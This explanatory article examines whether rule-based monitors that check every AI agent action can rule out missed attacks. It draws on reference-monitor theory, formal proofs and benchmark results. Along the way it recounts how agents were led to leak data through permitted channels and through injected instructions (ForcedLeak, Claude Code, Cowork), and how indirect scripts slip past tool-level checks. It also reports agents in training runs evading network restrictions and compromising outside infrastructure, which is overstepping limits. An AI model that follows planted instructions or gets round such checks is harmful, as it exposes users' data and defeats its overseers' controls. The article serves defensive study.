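# Can rules that check every action guarantee no missed attacks? What complete mediation does and does not secure in AI agents

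## What does it mean for a security rule to miss an attack?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so the text it produces can open files, send emails and change calendar entries. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a schema (a formal description of the arguments the tool takes). The model responds with either ordinary prose or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. The developer's program reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from the longer text. OpenAI's *Function calling* illustrates the same exchange with a weather lookup, in which the program runs the requested tool, sends back a reading of 25 degrees and receives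 a sentence about the weather in Paris.

A security check can run between the request and its execution. For example, an ordinary program can inspect a request to email a certain file to a certain address and refuse it before anything is sent. Where the check can run depends on who runs the tool. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. With a server tool, the developer's code does not run between the request and its execution.

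### Prompt injection and the untrusted model

Much of what an agent reads, such as web pages, incoming mail and shared documents, comes from people other than its user. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in that material and the model acts on them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without any access to the recruiter's system.

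The title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database engine separately, so that it never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it predicts the next token (roughly, the next piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

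*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, extends this advice into a general stance that the model should be treated the way an operating system treats a program it knows nothing about. Calling the model "untrusted" means that the security argument assumes nothing about its behaviour, not that anyone believes it is malicious. Prompt injection alone would not require so strong a stance, but the paper discusses an incident that gives a good reason for it. Agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs, with some model-level safeguards switched off, got around their network restrictions and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without direction from an outside attacker. A check on actions works the same way whether the request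 comes from a planted instruction, a mistake or a goal that nobody intended.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences inside the model, such as better training, can substantially reduce successful attacks. But it argues against relying on them alone, because whether an action goes ahead would then depend on how the model interprets text that the attacker controls.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

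The idea of putting a small trusted program between an untrusted one and everything of value is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them could write and run their own programs on it, and any of them might be hostile. Keeping outsiders off the machine does not stop a malicious user who already has legitimate access, so the defence has to be inside the machine, at the point where programs request data.

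Anderson called the defence a reference monitor. It checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of the kinds of reference authorised for the program's user. The list amounts to a matrix in which each row is a user or program, each column is a file or device, and each entry holds the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. An AI agent resembles the suspect program fairly closely, because it is already inside the system, has real permissions and is open to outside influence.

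The report attaches three requirements to any mechanism that implements the idea:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a hostile program could otherwise just alter it.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The second requirement is that the check always be invoked. Anderson reasoned that if the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Honeywell's 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system, a commercial system of the day, did not meet this standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but the program relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched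 off. The check was therefore not always invoked. Counting the operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large for anyone to analyse completely.

Anderson also acknowledged that the guarantee holds only if the system identifies its users correctly, someone guards the premises and the communication lines, and the hardware works.

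Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, corresponds to Anderson's second requirement: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also calls for skepticism toward any design that saves time by remembering an earlier answer, because the permission may have changed since. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, apply the principle to agents that send email and make payments, and insist that each attempt be checked even if an earlier one passed.

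Another of the eight principles is fail-safe defaults, now better known as default deny, under which the system refuses anything that no rule explicitly permits. The argument for it is that mistakes in the rules are easier to notice. A legitimate user who is refused because of a forgotten permission will complain, whereas a forgotten entry in a list of prohibitions allows access, which Saltzer and Schroeder observe may go unnoticed in normal use.

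Designers of agent security systems have adopted this architecture largely unchanged. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), for instance, the monitor intercepts a proposed action and sends a description of its type, arguments and context to a policy engine, which evaluates rules written in Datalog, a logic-based query language. If the engine allows the action, the monitor passes it to the tool. Otherwise, the monitor blocks it and returns an explanation or an error message to the caller. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor blocks an email before it is sent. According to *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for command-line agents, the main alternative in use is to have a second language model review each proposed command.

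### Forbidden by what?

The term "miss" comes from the study of detectors. If we treat the monitor as a detector of forbidden actions and count a refusal as a positive result, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Monitor refuses | Monitor allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden action** | True positive | False negative (a miss) |
| **Acceptable action** | False positive | True negative |

Nobody can fill in the table without first settling what "forbidden" means. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noticed this difficulty when they defined "unauthorized". They call a release of information unauthorised if it is "contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information", and add that it may also break the constraints the system was supposed to enforce. Their definition therefore depends on that person's wishes, which the enforced constraints may or may not match.

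For agents, the two standards are the written policy, meaning the formal rules that the monitor evaluates, and the intended constraint, meaning what the people who wrote those rules wanted to prevent. Suppose an office assistant agent can read files, send email and share folders. The only thing its owners want to prevent is confidential documents reaching outsiders. They write one rule, which refuses email to any address outside the company and allows everything else. Suppose also that every action reaches the monitor with an accurate description and that the monitor applies the rule without error. The monitor then receives four actions.

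| Action | Monitor's decision | Judged by the written policy | Judged by the intended constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a confidential report to an outside address | Refuses | True positive | True positive |
| Email a press release to an outside address | Refuses | True positive | False positive |
| Email a lunch note to a colleague | Allows | True negative | True negative |
| Share a confidential folder with an outsider by link | Allows | True negative | False negative (a miss) |

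The monitor made no errors under the written policy, but under the intended constraint it missed one of the two forbidden actions and blocked one of the two acceptable ones. The monitor and its decisions are the same in both columns. A claim that this system has zero false negatives is therefore true under the written policy and false under the intended constraint, and someone who hears the claim can't tell which standard applies unless it is stated.

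*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on a real product that, like the folder link, got past the rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked a human to approve many of the commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its designers had left a common network diagnostic on the list of commands that needed no approval. An instruction planted in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys and send them off the machine through that diagnostic, which the rules permitted.

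When people speak of a missed attack without qualification, they surely mean one that violates the intended constraint, whether or not it violates the written policy. An attacker who wants a confidential report does not care whether taking it breaks a written rule, and after the loss neither does the owner. The written policy still has advantages as a standard, because it is precise, a program can evaluate it, and people can prove theorems about it. An intended constraint may be vague even to those who hold it. They may not know, for example, whether a press release is confidential on the day before publication. *Agenra* (2026), which presents an agent authorisation system whose core has machine-checked proofs, aims to block calls that violate the installed policy, even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The paper also states clearly that the monitor cannot enforce a requirement that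 was intended but left out of the policy, which seems the honest way to describe such a guarantee.

The owners of the office assistant could tighten the rule to refuse all sharing with outsiders. That would stop the folder link, but it would also block the folder that the company's outside auditors need. If they refused only confidential material, the monitor would need a way to know which material is confidential. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor that can hold an action back while its status is unclear, is based on the claim that this difficulty is general. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where the data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on the user's intent, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse must therefore let through some unauthorised actions or block some authorised ones.

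### Deterministic, complete, correct

A check is deterministic if the same input always gets the same decision, complete if every action goes through it, and correct if the decision is the one its owners wanted. A check can have any one of these properties without the other two. Advocates often recommend rule-based checks as "deterministic", and people tend to assume such checks are also complete and correct.

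Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (2026) describes a check that was deterministic but incomplete. A demonstration customer-support agent for a bank had to ensure that nobody read or changed a sensitive customer's data without verified authorisation. For deposit accounts, it had a deterministic server-side gate that had passed its tests. The services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later and never called the gate. On 72 synthetic test prompts, the agent violated the requirement at a rate of 8%. A more defensive prompt reduced the rate to 6%, and a single rule applied across all the services reduced it to zero without refusing any legitimate requests in this test. Microsoft warns that the figures illustrate a workflow and do not estimate how common the problem is. Whatever the rates, the fault was in the gate's coverage, since it gave the right answer wherever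 it ran.

A check can also be complete without being deterministic. A second language model can review every proposed command, for example, but its verdict on the same command may differ from one run to the next. Forcing the model to give repeatable answers would not help much, because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, an attacker can alter the input until a repeatable model produces the wrong output. Determinism can also help the attacker, because a gap in a fixed rule is there at every attempt.

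The monitor in the office example was both deterministic and complete, and it still let the folder go. A monitor that inspects every action and then allows it also has both properties, but it protects nothing. A monitor that refuses every action has them too. It never misses an attack by either standard, but the assistant it guards can't do any work.

The folder could also have leaked in another way. Suppose the owners had written a better rule, one that forbids sharing confidential folders with outsiders, but the folder-sharing tool never called the monitor. The outsider would receive the same link. In the original example, the monitor checked the action and found no rule against it, so somebody has to write one. Here the rule already exists but has no effect until somebody routes the sharing tool through the monitor.

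## What does complete mediation guarantee?

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly sets out the usual argument for checking what an agent does instead of what it reads. Detecting disguised malicious instructions is an open-ended problem because an attacker can always invent another disguise. Whether a transfer exceeds a fixed dollar limit has a definite answer, and a program can check it without determining whether anyone has tricked the agent.

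The article's example is a procurement agent that may approve invoices of up to $50,000 from vendors on an approved register, with a person signing off on anything above $10,000. A planted instruction leads the agent to propose paying $1.2 million. The checking program compares that amount with the limit, discards the action and notifies a person, so the payment system never receives a request. This works only because the proposal is a tool call with the vendor and the amount in separate fields. If the agent wrote the proposal in prose, another language model would have to interpret it, and an attacker might mislead that model too. Some decisions, such as whether an email is a phishing attempt, have no fields to compare. For these decisions, the article recommends limiting the damage a wrong answer can do.

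The program can determine definitively only whether a payment meets the rules on limits and vendors. A forged $9,000 invoice in an approved vendor's name would satisfy every rule in the example, and nobody would have to approve it.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, favour such checks because better models make violations rarer but don't rule them out. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the share of runs that broke the security and safety requirements fell from 52% to 20%. A hospital that must prevent every leak of its patient database needs to know whether its system can rule leaks out, even under attack, and a failure rate measured in a test can't establish that. The researchers also reviewed the requirements of three benchmarks and judged that conventional program checks could enforce 74% of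 them, nearly always with a check as simple as validating a tool's arguments. The agents in these benchmarks have narrow jobs and fixed sets of tools, so the share is probably lower for a general-purpose assistant.

### The contract and the admissibility test

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) turns the argument into a theorem. It studies agents that look for weaknesses in a client's websites by attacking them. Such an agent can't refuse every attack, since attacking is its job, but it may attack only the targets the client has authorised, and only by the agreed methods.

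In the running example, a security firm's engagement letter lets the agent test every subdomain of the client's domain. It may use only GET and HEAD, two kinds of web request that ask for information. It may not touch local files or start programs, it has a total of 10,000 requests, and its reports may go only to the operator's dashboard. The authors translate the letter into a contract, which is their name for a written policy with these parts:

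- **Scope:** the targets that the agent may act on, such as network destinations.
- **Allowed effects:** the kinds of action, with their parameters, that the agent may perform on those targets.
- **Forbidden effects:** actions that the monitor refuses even if they also appear among the allowed effects.
- **Budget:** a cap on each resource that the monitor counts, with a rule that gives every event a cost.
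- **Disclosure:** the classes of data that may go to each destination, with a rule that reads off the data flows an event declares.

An event records one attempted effect. It holds the class of effect (network access, file access or running a program), the parameters, the time, and the identity of the agent. A trace is a finite sequence of events. Given the trace so far, a new event is admissible if its target is in scope, its description is among the allowed effects and not among the forbidden ones, it keeps every resource within budget, and the contract permits every data flow that it declares. For an event e that follows events e₁ to eₙ, the budget condition for each resource is

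cost(e) + cost(e₁) + … + cost(eₙ) ≤ budget.

This condition depends on earlier events, while the others depend only on the new event. A trace satisfies the contract if every event in it was admissible given the events before it.

The test always produces an answer if a program can evaluate each part of the contract. If the monitor keeps running totals, the work per event grows only with the number of budgets and declared data flows. David and colleagues contrast this with vetting a tool in advance, where no procedure can always tell whether the tool will ever attempt a forbidden effect. Someone could write a tool that simulates an arbitrary program and performs a forbidden effect only if that program eventually stops. Such a procedure would then also tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. A monitor avoids the problem because it only has to judge the event it has just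 received.

### Six requests

The example continues with six requests from the agent.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. GET the user list from the client's API server | Allow | In scope, permitted method, within budget |
| 2. HEAD to the client's login server | Allow | In scope, permitted method, within budget |
| 3. GET the admin page on the API server, which answers with a redirect to a different domain | Allow | The server that the agent asked for is in scope |
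| 4. GET the page that the redirect points to | Refuse | The new domain is out of scope |
| 5. POST a test attack to the login page | Refuse | POST is not an allowed method |
| 6. GET an address on an attacker's server, with data attached | Refuse | Neither the target nor the destination of the data is authorised |

David and colleagues work through only the first four requests in formal notation, but the same test decides the rest. Only the three allowed requests enter the trace, so the agent has used 3 of its 10,000 requests and the trace satisfies the contract. If the monitor had allowed the fourth request, the four-event trace would have been proof of a violation. In this sense, satisfying a contract is a safety property, because any violation shows up within a finite number of events.

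The redirect leads to a domain whose name resembles the client's, and the client may well own it. The engagement letter doesn't mention redirects or specify whether a subdomain that points to another company's servers is in scope. Somebody has to settle such questions before a monitor can run, so the formal contract will contain decisions that aren't in the letter.

The sixth request results from a prompt injection. A page on the client's API server contained hidden instructions to send the agent's findings to the attacker, and the agent followed them. The monitor refuses the request without any information about the hidden instructions.

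### The proof

The monitor is a fixed function of the proposed event, the trace so far and the contract. If the event is admissible, the monitor allows it and adds it to the trace. Otherwise it refuses the event and leaves the trace as it was. Let P be any finite sequence of proposed events, and let Run(P) be the trace of allowed events that the monitor produces from it. The enforcement-soundness theorem reads:

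For every finite P, Run(P) satisfies the contract.

The proof is by induction on the length of P. If the agent has proposed nothing, the trace is empty and contains no event that could violate the contract. Now suppose the trace satisfies the contract after some number of proposals, and the agent proposes one more event. If the monitor refuses the event, the trace is unchanged and still satisfies the contract. If the monitor allows it, the event was admissible given the trace so far. Appending it does not change what came before any earlier event, so those events remain admissible and the longer trace also satisfies the contract.

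In this argument, the model only supplies P, the finite sequence of proposed actions. The theorem covers every such sequence, including those from a manipulated model or one that learns from each refusal. The proof therefore requires no assumptions about the model's training, intentions or resistance to prompt injection. Greater capability does not help a model get around the theorem itself, but it may help the model find places where the theorem's assumptions fail.

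The result is also nearly true by definition. A trace satisfies the contract when each of its events passes the admissibility test, and the monitor allows exactly the events that pass that test. A false negative under the written policy would be an inadmissible event that the monitor allowed, which the monitor's definition rules out. The theorem therefore guarantees zero misses, but only against the written policy, and it holds even for a contract that permits everything.

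The only nontrivial part of the induction is its treatment of history. Suppose the agent has made 9,999 of its 10,000 allowed requests and sends two more at the same moment. If the monitor checked both against the old total, both would pass and the agent would exceed its budget. The theorem excludes this because its monitor handles events one at a time and updates the trace after each one, and a real monitor has to do the same.

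A measured violation rate of zero can arise in the same way. Hong and colleagues also tested a medical-records agent under a policy of 88 rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) point out in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that Hong's team wrote checks for 23 of those rules and counted violations of the same 23. The violation rate with the checks on was therefore 0% by construction. Mondl's team used language models to translate more of the policy into formal rules, added some constraints from the Hong team's tool code, and replayed the runs. These rules would have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs with adversarial prompts.

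The broader rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to write anything. The two rules that applied most often required the agent to restate which patient it was dealing with, and to get confirmation, before writing. Many of the blocked runs may have skipped a procedure without endangering anyone, so these figures should not be read as counts of harmful runs. The comparison does show that the original result of zero covered only 23 rules and left the other 65 unmeasured.

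*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proves a similar theorem with more content. In its system, the agent must attach a formal proof to each tool call showing that the call will keep to agreed constraints, and a trusted program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is valid. In one example, a travel agency's agent books a family's trip within a budget of 2,000 euros and may send a passport only to the designated consulate. If an injected message tells the agent to send the passport somewhere else, that call never runs because no valid proof for it exists.

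Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold at every instant, whatever the agent does. These constraints apply to the results of an action, such as total spending, so the Airlock needs a model of everything each tool might do. The theorem assumes that this model covers every state a tool can pass through while it runs. If a booking service charged a fee that the model left out, the agent could supply a valid proof and the family could still overspend.

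### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about sequences of events. To apply it to a running agent, David and colleagues add the Effect Observability Assumption. It holds that every effect of the kinds in question corresponds to an event, and that the monitor checks every such event before the effect takes place. With the conditions that the authors attach to it, the full list is:

- Every effect maps to a correct event.
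- Every event reaches the monitor before execution.
- An event that the monitor has refused cannot run anyway.
- The monitor is sound, which means that it applies the test correctly and nobody can tamper with it.

Whether an effect maps to a correct event depends partly on where the monitor sits. An operating system can see that a program is opening a connection to a certain server, but if the connection is encrypted, it can't see whether the request is a GET or a POST. To enforce the rule about methods, the monitor has to sit where the request is readable, such as in the tool itself or in a proxy (a program that relays web requests).

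The disclosure part of the contract also requires events to declare all their data flows, because the monitor checks only the flows that an event declares. If the component that prepares events fails to declare that a request carries a vulnerability report, the monitor has no declared flow to refuse. The guarantee also excludes data hidden in the content or timing of permitted requests. When the attacker runs the website under test and sees everything the agent sends it, the disclosure guarantee holds only in part, because the interaction is itself a disclosure. The limits on targets and methods still hold in that case.

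The guarantee depends on the monitor, the points where the system intercepts effects, and the contract all being correct. Together these form the trusted computing base, which does not include the model. The paper notes that the monitor enforces the contract as written, including any mistakes.

Other designs depend on similar conditions. The guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also requires the monitor to intercept every relevant action before its external effect. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a framework for combining several security controls in one agent, has a theorem that holds even if the model and everything an attacker can write are hostile, but complete mediation is one of its seven conditions. The paper adds that a single reachable path around the check voids the guarantee for that class of effects, even if the check on the main path is correct. If a company routes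 99 of its agent's 100 tools through the monitor, the theorem covers only actions taken through those 99 tools, not everything the agent can do.

### What Lean checks

David and colleagues wrote their definitions and main theorems in Lean 4, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. This is strong evidence that the reasoning has no gap, such as a missed case in the induction or an unstated assumption.

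Lean checked that if a function goes through a list of events and keeps only those that pass the admissibility test, the list it returns satisfies the contract. This theorem does not cover real tools, networks or files. The paper uses the Effect Observability Assumption afterwards, when it argues in prose from the theorem to the behaviour of deployed agents. Elsewhere, its Lean files contain a small model of a deployment, in which complete mediation is a flag that is either true or false. Lean can prove what follows if the flag is true, but someone has to inspect the actual system to find out whether its mediation is complete. The paper also presents no working monitor, so there is no code to compare with the definition.

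*Tether* uses Lean on the policy itself. Users can state an invariant, for example that secret data never enters the agent's context, and a language model tries to write a Lean proof that the written policy preserves it through every finite sequence of allowed actions. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so the model's mistakes do no harm. For the policy in the paper's experiments, the theorem covers seven invariants. Such a proof can reveal that rules that are sensible individually together permit something their author didn't expect. But people write both the rules and the invariants, and an author who overlooked a way for data to leave when writing the rules may also overlook it when writing the invariants.

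Ciliberto and colleagues explain that a proof relates a system to a model of that system and can't establish that the model fits the world. They divide what remains to be established into fidelity, which requires the system's records to describe the world correctly, and adequacy, which requires that the system's owners would call a situation safe whenever the records show it as compliant.

### Where a miss can still occur

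Under these assumptions, an attack can get past a working monitor in only three ways. Suppose an effect forbidden by the intended constraint has occurred. It may have bypassed the monitor, either because no event for it reached the monitor beforehand or because it went ahead after a refusal. An event may have reached the monitor in time but misdescribed the effect, so the monitor ruled on something other than what happened. Otherwise, the monitor received an accurate event in time and allowed it. A working monitor allows only what the written policy permits, so the policy must have permitted something the intended constraint forbids.

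The office assistant from earlier, whose owners want to keep confidential documents from outsiders, can fail in each of these ways.

| How the miss happens | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The effect bypasses the monitor | A rule forbids sharing the confidential folder with outsiders, but the sharing tool never calls the monitor | Route the tool through the monitor |
| The event misdescribes the effect | The agent emails a confidential report to an internal mailing list that forwards to an outsider, and the event shows only the internal address | Give the monitor the list's actual recipients |
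| The written policy allows the event | The monitor receives an accurate description of the folder link and has no rule against it | Write the rule |

One loss can have several of these causes at once. If the sharing tool bypasses the monitor and the policy has no rule about sharing, the owners have to fix both before the folder is safe.

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system that judges agents' tools by rules in a logic-programming language, gives a similar account of how deterministic rules go wrong. It lists wrong rules and missing exceptions, which are faults in the written policy, and incomplete facts about a tool, which lead to misdescribed events. The breakdown doesn't cover a monitor that has a bug or that an attacker has altered, because the derivation assumes that the monitor works. Anderson addressed that danger by requiring that a monitor be tamper-proof and small enough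 to analyse.

Whether a failure comes from a misdescribed event or a faulty policy depends on what an event is supposed to contain. O'Reilly's article recounts ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce platform that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. They showed that an attacker could plant instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, it would send customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, but its registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

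If an event only has to name the destination, this event was correct and the written policy allowed it. The rule was presumably sound when Salesforce wrote it but became unsound when the domain changed hands. If an event should also show who controls the destination, the loss came from a misdescribed event. Salesforce could have prevented the loss by removing the expired domain from the list or by checking who owned the domain at each request.

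## Does every action reach the check?

Suppose the owners of the office assistant have dealt with the folder link. They have written rules for email and sharing, and every call to either tool passes through the monitor. The assistant can also run short programs, which it uses to tidy spreadsheets. One of those programs could open its own network connection and send out a confidential report. Neither rule would apply, because the assistant would make no email or sharing call. The monitor would receive only a request to run a program, which the policy allows.

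Whether the script's connection reaches a check depends on where the owners have put the monitor. There are four usual places.

| Position | What the monitor receives | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | Tool calls, their arguments and the conversation so far | Code that runs with the agent's permissions and never calls the check |
| Tool gateway | The name and arguments of each tool call | Whatever a tool does after it starts, and tools outside the gateway |
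| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | Effects inside other services, and harm that lies in the meaning of the data |
| Network edge | The destination of each connection, and its content if the proxy can decrypt it | Damage on the agent's own machine, and data sent to an approved destination |

### Inside the agent program and at the gateway

The easiest check to add is a software library that the agent program calls before running a tool. Son (2026) objects in *Governed MCP* that such a library can't be a security boundary, because it runs in the same process as the agent and with the same permissions. Code in that process can leave out the library, replace its functions or change its verdict, even if the library has no bugs. The objection is strongest when the model can run code in the process or edit the program's files. A model that can only return text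 to a program can't do this, but the developers may still forget to call the check for a new tool, as happened with Microsoft's bank agent.

Checks that developers add tool by tool tend to be uneven. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, reports experiments on three command-line agents already in use. In one experiment, a tool enforced a boundary that another tool lacked. In another, a process kept running after it was reported stopped, an example of an action going ahead despite a refusal.

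With a gateway, developers don't have to build the check into each tool. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a common format for listing and calling tools. MCP calls have the same form whichever framework produced them, so Son argues that one gateway can cover them all.

However, the gateway has no information about what happens after the tool starts, and the operation that runs may not be the one it approved. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a malicious add-on can replace the program behind a trusted tool's name. The paper recommends listing tools in a register that nobody can alter during operation and that records where each tool came from.

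### In the operating system and at the network edge

An ordinary program has to ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. This request is known as a system call. A monitor at this level would receive the connection request from the office assistant's script, whichever program made it.

A check with this wider coverage has less information about what an action means. *AgentKernel* (2026) gives the example of a malicious instruction inside a tool's reply. The reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. The paper compares this with a firewall that inspects network packets but can't recognise a database attack inside them.

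An operating-system monitor also covers only the processes inside its boundary. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system limits the files and network domains that a command can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox covers shell commands and every process they start, so it would cover the script. The agent's file tools, its MCP servers and its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) all run outside it. If an administrator blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, the agent's own file-reading tool may still be able to read it, because that tool follows separate permission rules. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the whole agent program inside a container, virtual machine or similar enclosure for people who want one boundary around everything.

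Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If someone turns it on but it can't start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless an administrator has set the program to exit instead. This default lets people keep working, but it is the opposite of default deny because a fault in the protection leads to more access.

A proxy at the network edge decides which connections may leave, without needing to know which program made them or why. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise that shows why this is useful. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes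 had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment, such as blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of reach, would work in such a case.

A network check can still miss attacks if it judges traffic only by destination. An earlier version of Anthropic's sandbox documentation describes a built-in proxy that decides by the requested hostname and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic learned of this weakness from an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, that an outside party reported. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the connection because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work.

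Anthropic now thinks of approving a domain as allowing everything anyone can do through it. It added a proxy that inspects requests to its own servers and passes only those carrying the session token issued to that copy of Cowork. The proxy has to sit inside the virtual machine where Claude's code runs, because on Anthropic's servers a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer.

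No single position suits every rule, so designers combine several. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a reference monitor to be spread over several points, provided that together they check every security-relevant action before it runs and nothing can bypass them. The office could use a gateway to check email recipients and an operating-system check to stop scripts from opening connections. But security layers can interfere with each other. The virtual machine that contained Cowork also kept out the monitoring software that corporate customers run on their computers, and Anthropic could offer them only event logs after the fact.

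### How much do tool-level checks miss?

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the position of the check matters. ActPlane loads rules into the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and applies them there to file, process and network operations by the agent and every program the agent starts. It also labels the processes and files that certain data may have reached, so a rule can depend on earlier steps.

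The rules came from instruction files that software projects write for coding agents. The team sampled 38 that an operating system could check. Twenty concerned single events, such as deleting files from a protected directory, and 18 concerned sequences, such as committing changes without having run the tests. For each rule, a coding agent produced five traces, which are records of realistic work on a real project. Two complied with the rule and three violated it, for a total of 190 traces, of which 114 were violations. Each rule had one violation of each kind:

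- **Direct:** the agent performs the forbidden operation through a tool call.
- **Scripted:** the agent writes a script and later runs it, and the script performs the operation.
- **Hidden:** the operation sits in a supporting file, and the command that sets it off looks harmless.

The researchers replayed every trace under five systems and let the agent continue for up to five more steps. Three of the systems checked tool calls: a language model that judged each call, a set of text patterns, and FIDES, which tracks where the data in the agent's calls came from. The other two were ActPlane and a version of it that didn't explain its interventions to the agent.

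The tool-level systems detected 34% to 40% of the violations, and ActPlane detected 77.2%. All the systems performed about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-level systems did worse than ActPlane on scripted ones and scored close to zero on hidden ones. The test contained equal numbers of the three kinds, so a system that caught every direct violation and nothing else would have scored 33%. The overall percentages depend heavily on this mix and don't estimate how often agents take indirect routes in practice. The results show that a tool-level check can work well on the calls it receives and still miss most of the violations in a test like this one.

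The paper's main results table has a column of false negatives, but its numbers are not counts of missed attacks.

| System | Violations corrected (of 114) | "False negatives" (of 114) | Compliant traces wrongly stopped (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model filter | 44 | 70 | 28 |
| Text patterns | 38 | 76 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 73 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 87 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 28 | 18 |

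ActPlane without explanations has the most false negatives, although it detected 86 violations (75.4%). A violation counted as a success only if the agent then complied with the rule, and after a bare refusal it did so in just 27 cases. The other 59 counted as false negatives, along with the 28 violations that ActPlane did not detect. With explanations, ActPlane detected 88 violations and the agent complied in 86 of those cases, leaving 28 false negatives: 26 undetected violations and two that ActPlane detected but the agent did not correct.

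The 77.2% is the share of violations that set off a rule, and the share that ActPlane stopped in time may be lower. An ActPlane rule can block an operation before it happens, kill the process afterwards, or just notify the agent. Only blocking meets the requirement that a check come before the effect. About two thirds of the clauses in the full set of 607 translated rules, which includes the 38 in this test, only notify.

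In this test, one language model translated each written instruction into rules for the different systems without seeing the traces. Another judged the outcomes, knowing which traces were violations and whether the system had intervened. People reviewed the judgments that the model had flagged as doubtful and 50 others chosen at random, and agreed with all of them. Repeating the test with a different model as agent and judge produced the same ranking, with ActPlane first.

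Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to the translation. Rules that were too narrow missed violations, and rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 wrongful interventions. The researchers then gave the translating model the evidence from each failed trace and let it revise the rule once. They report that detection rose to 94.7%. But they reran only the 28 failed traces, so the test doesn't show whether the revised rules would obstruct acceptable work more often. The 94.7% figure also doesn't quite match the paper's report that 26 of the 28 traces were corrected, which would put detection at 98% or more.

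A larger test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that an agent can complete only by causing some harm, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. Before each run, a language model read the task description and wrote rules for ActPlane. It wrote no rules for 58 tasks because it found nothing concrete to forbid, and the paper's prevention rate excludes those tasks. Without ActPlane, the agent produced 106 unsafe outcomes. With it, 78 of those cases ended before the harm was complete and 28 did not, a prevention rate of 74%. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

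The 28 remaining cases had three causes. In some, the harm was in a chat message, which leaves nothing for an operating system to check. In others, it was in the content of a file, and ActPlane's rules cover which files a program writes, not what it writes in them. In the rest, the agent changed something inside a separate service, such as a database. The model had written a suitable rule for these cases, but the change was made through a route that ActPlane does not monitor.

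### Services that act for the agent

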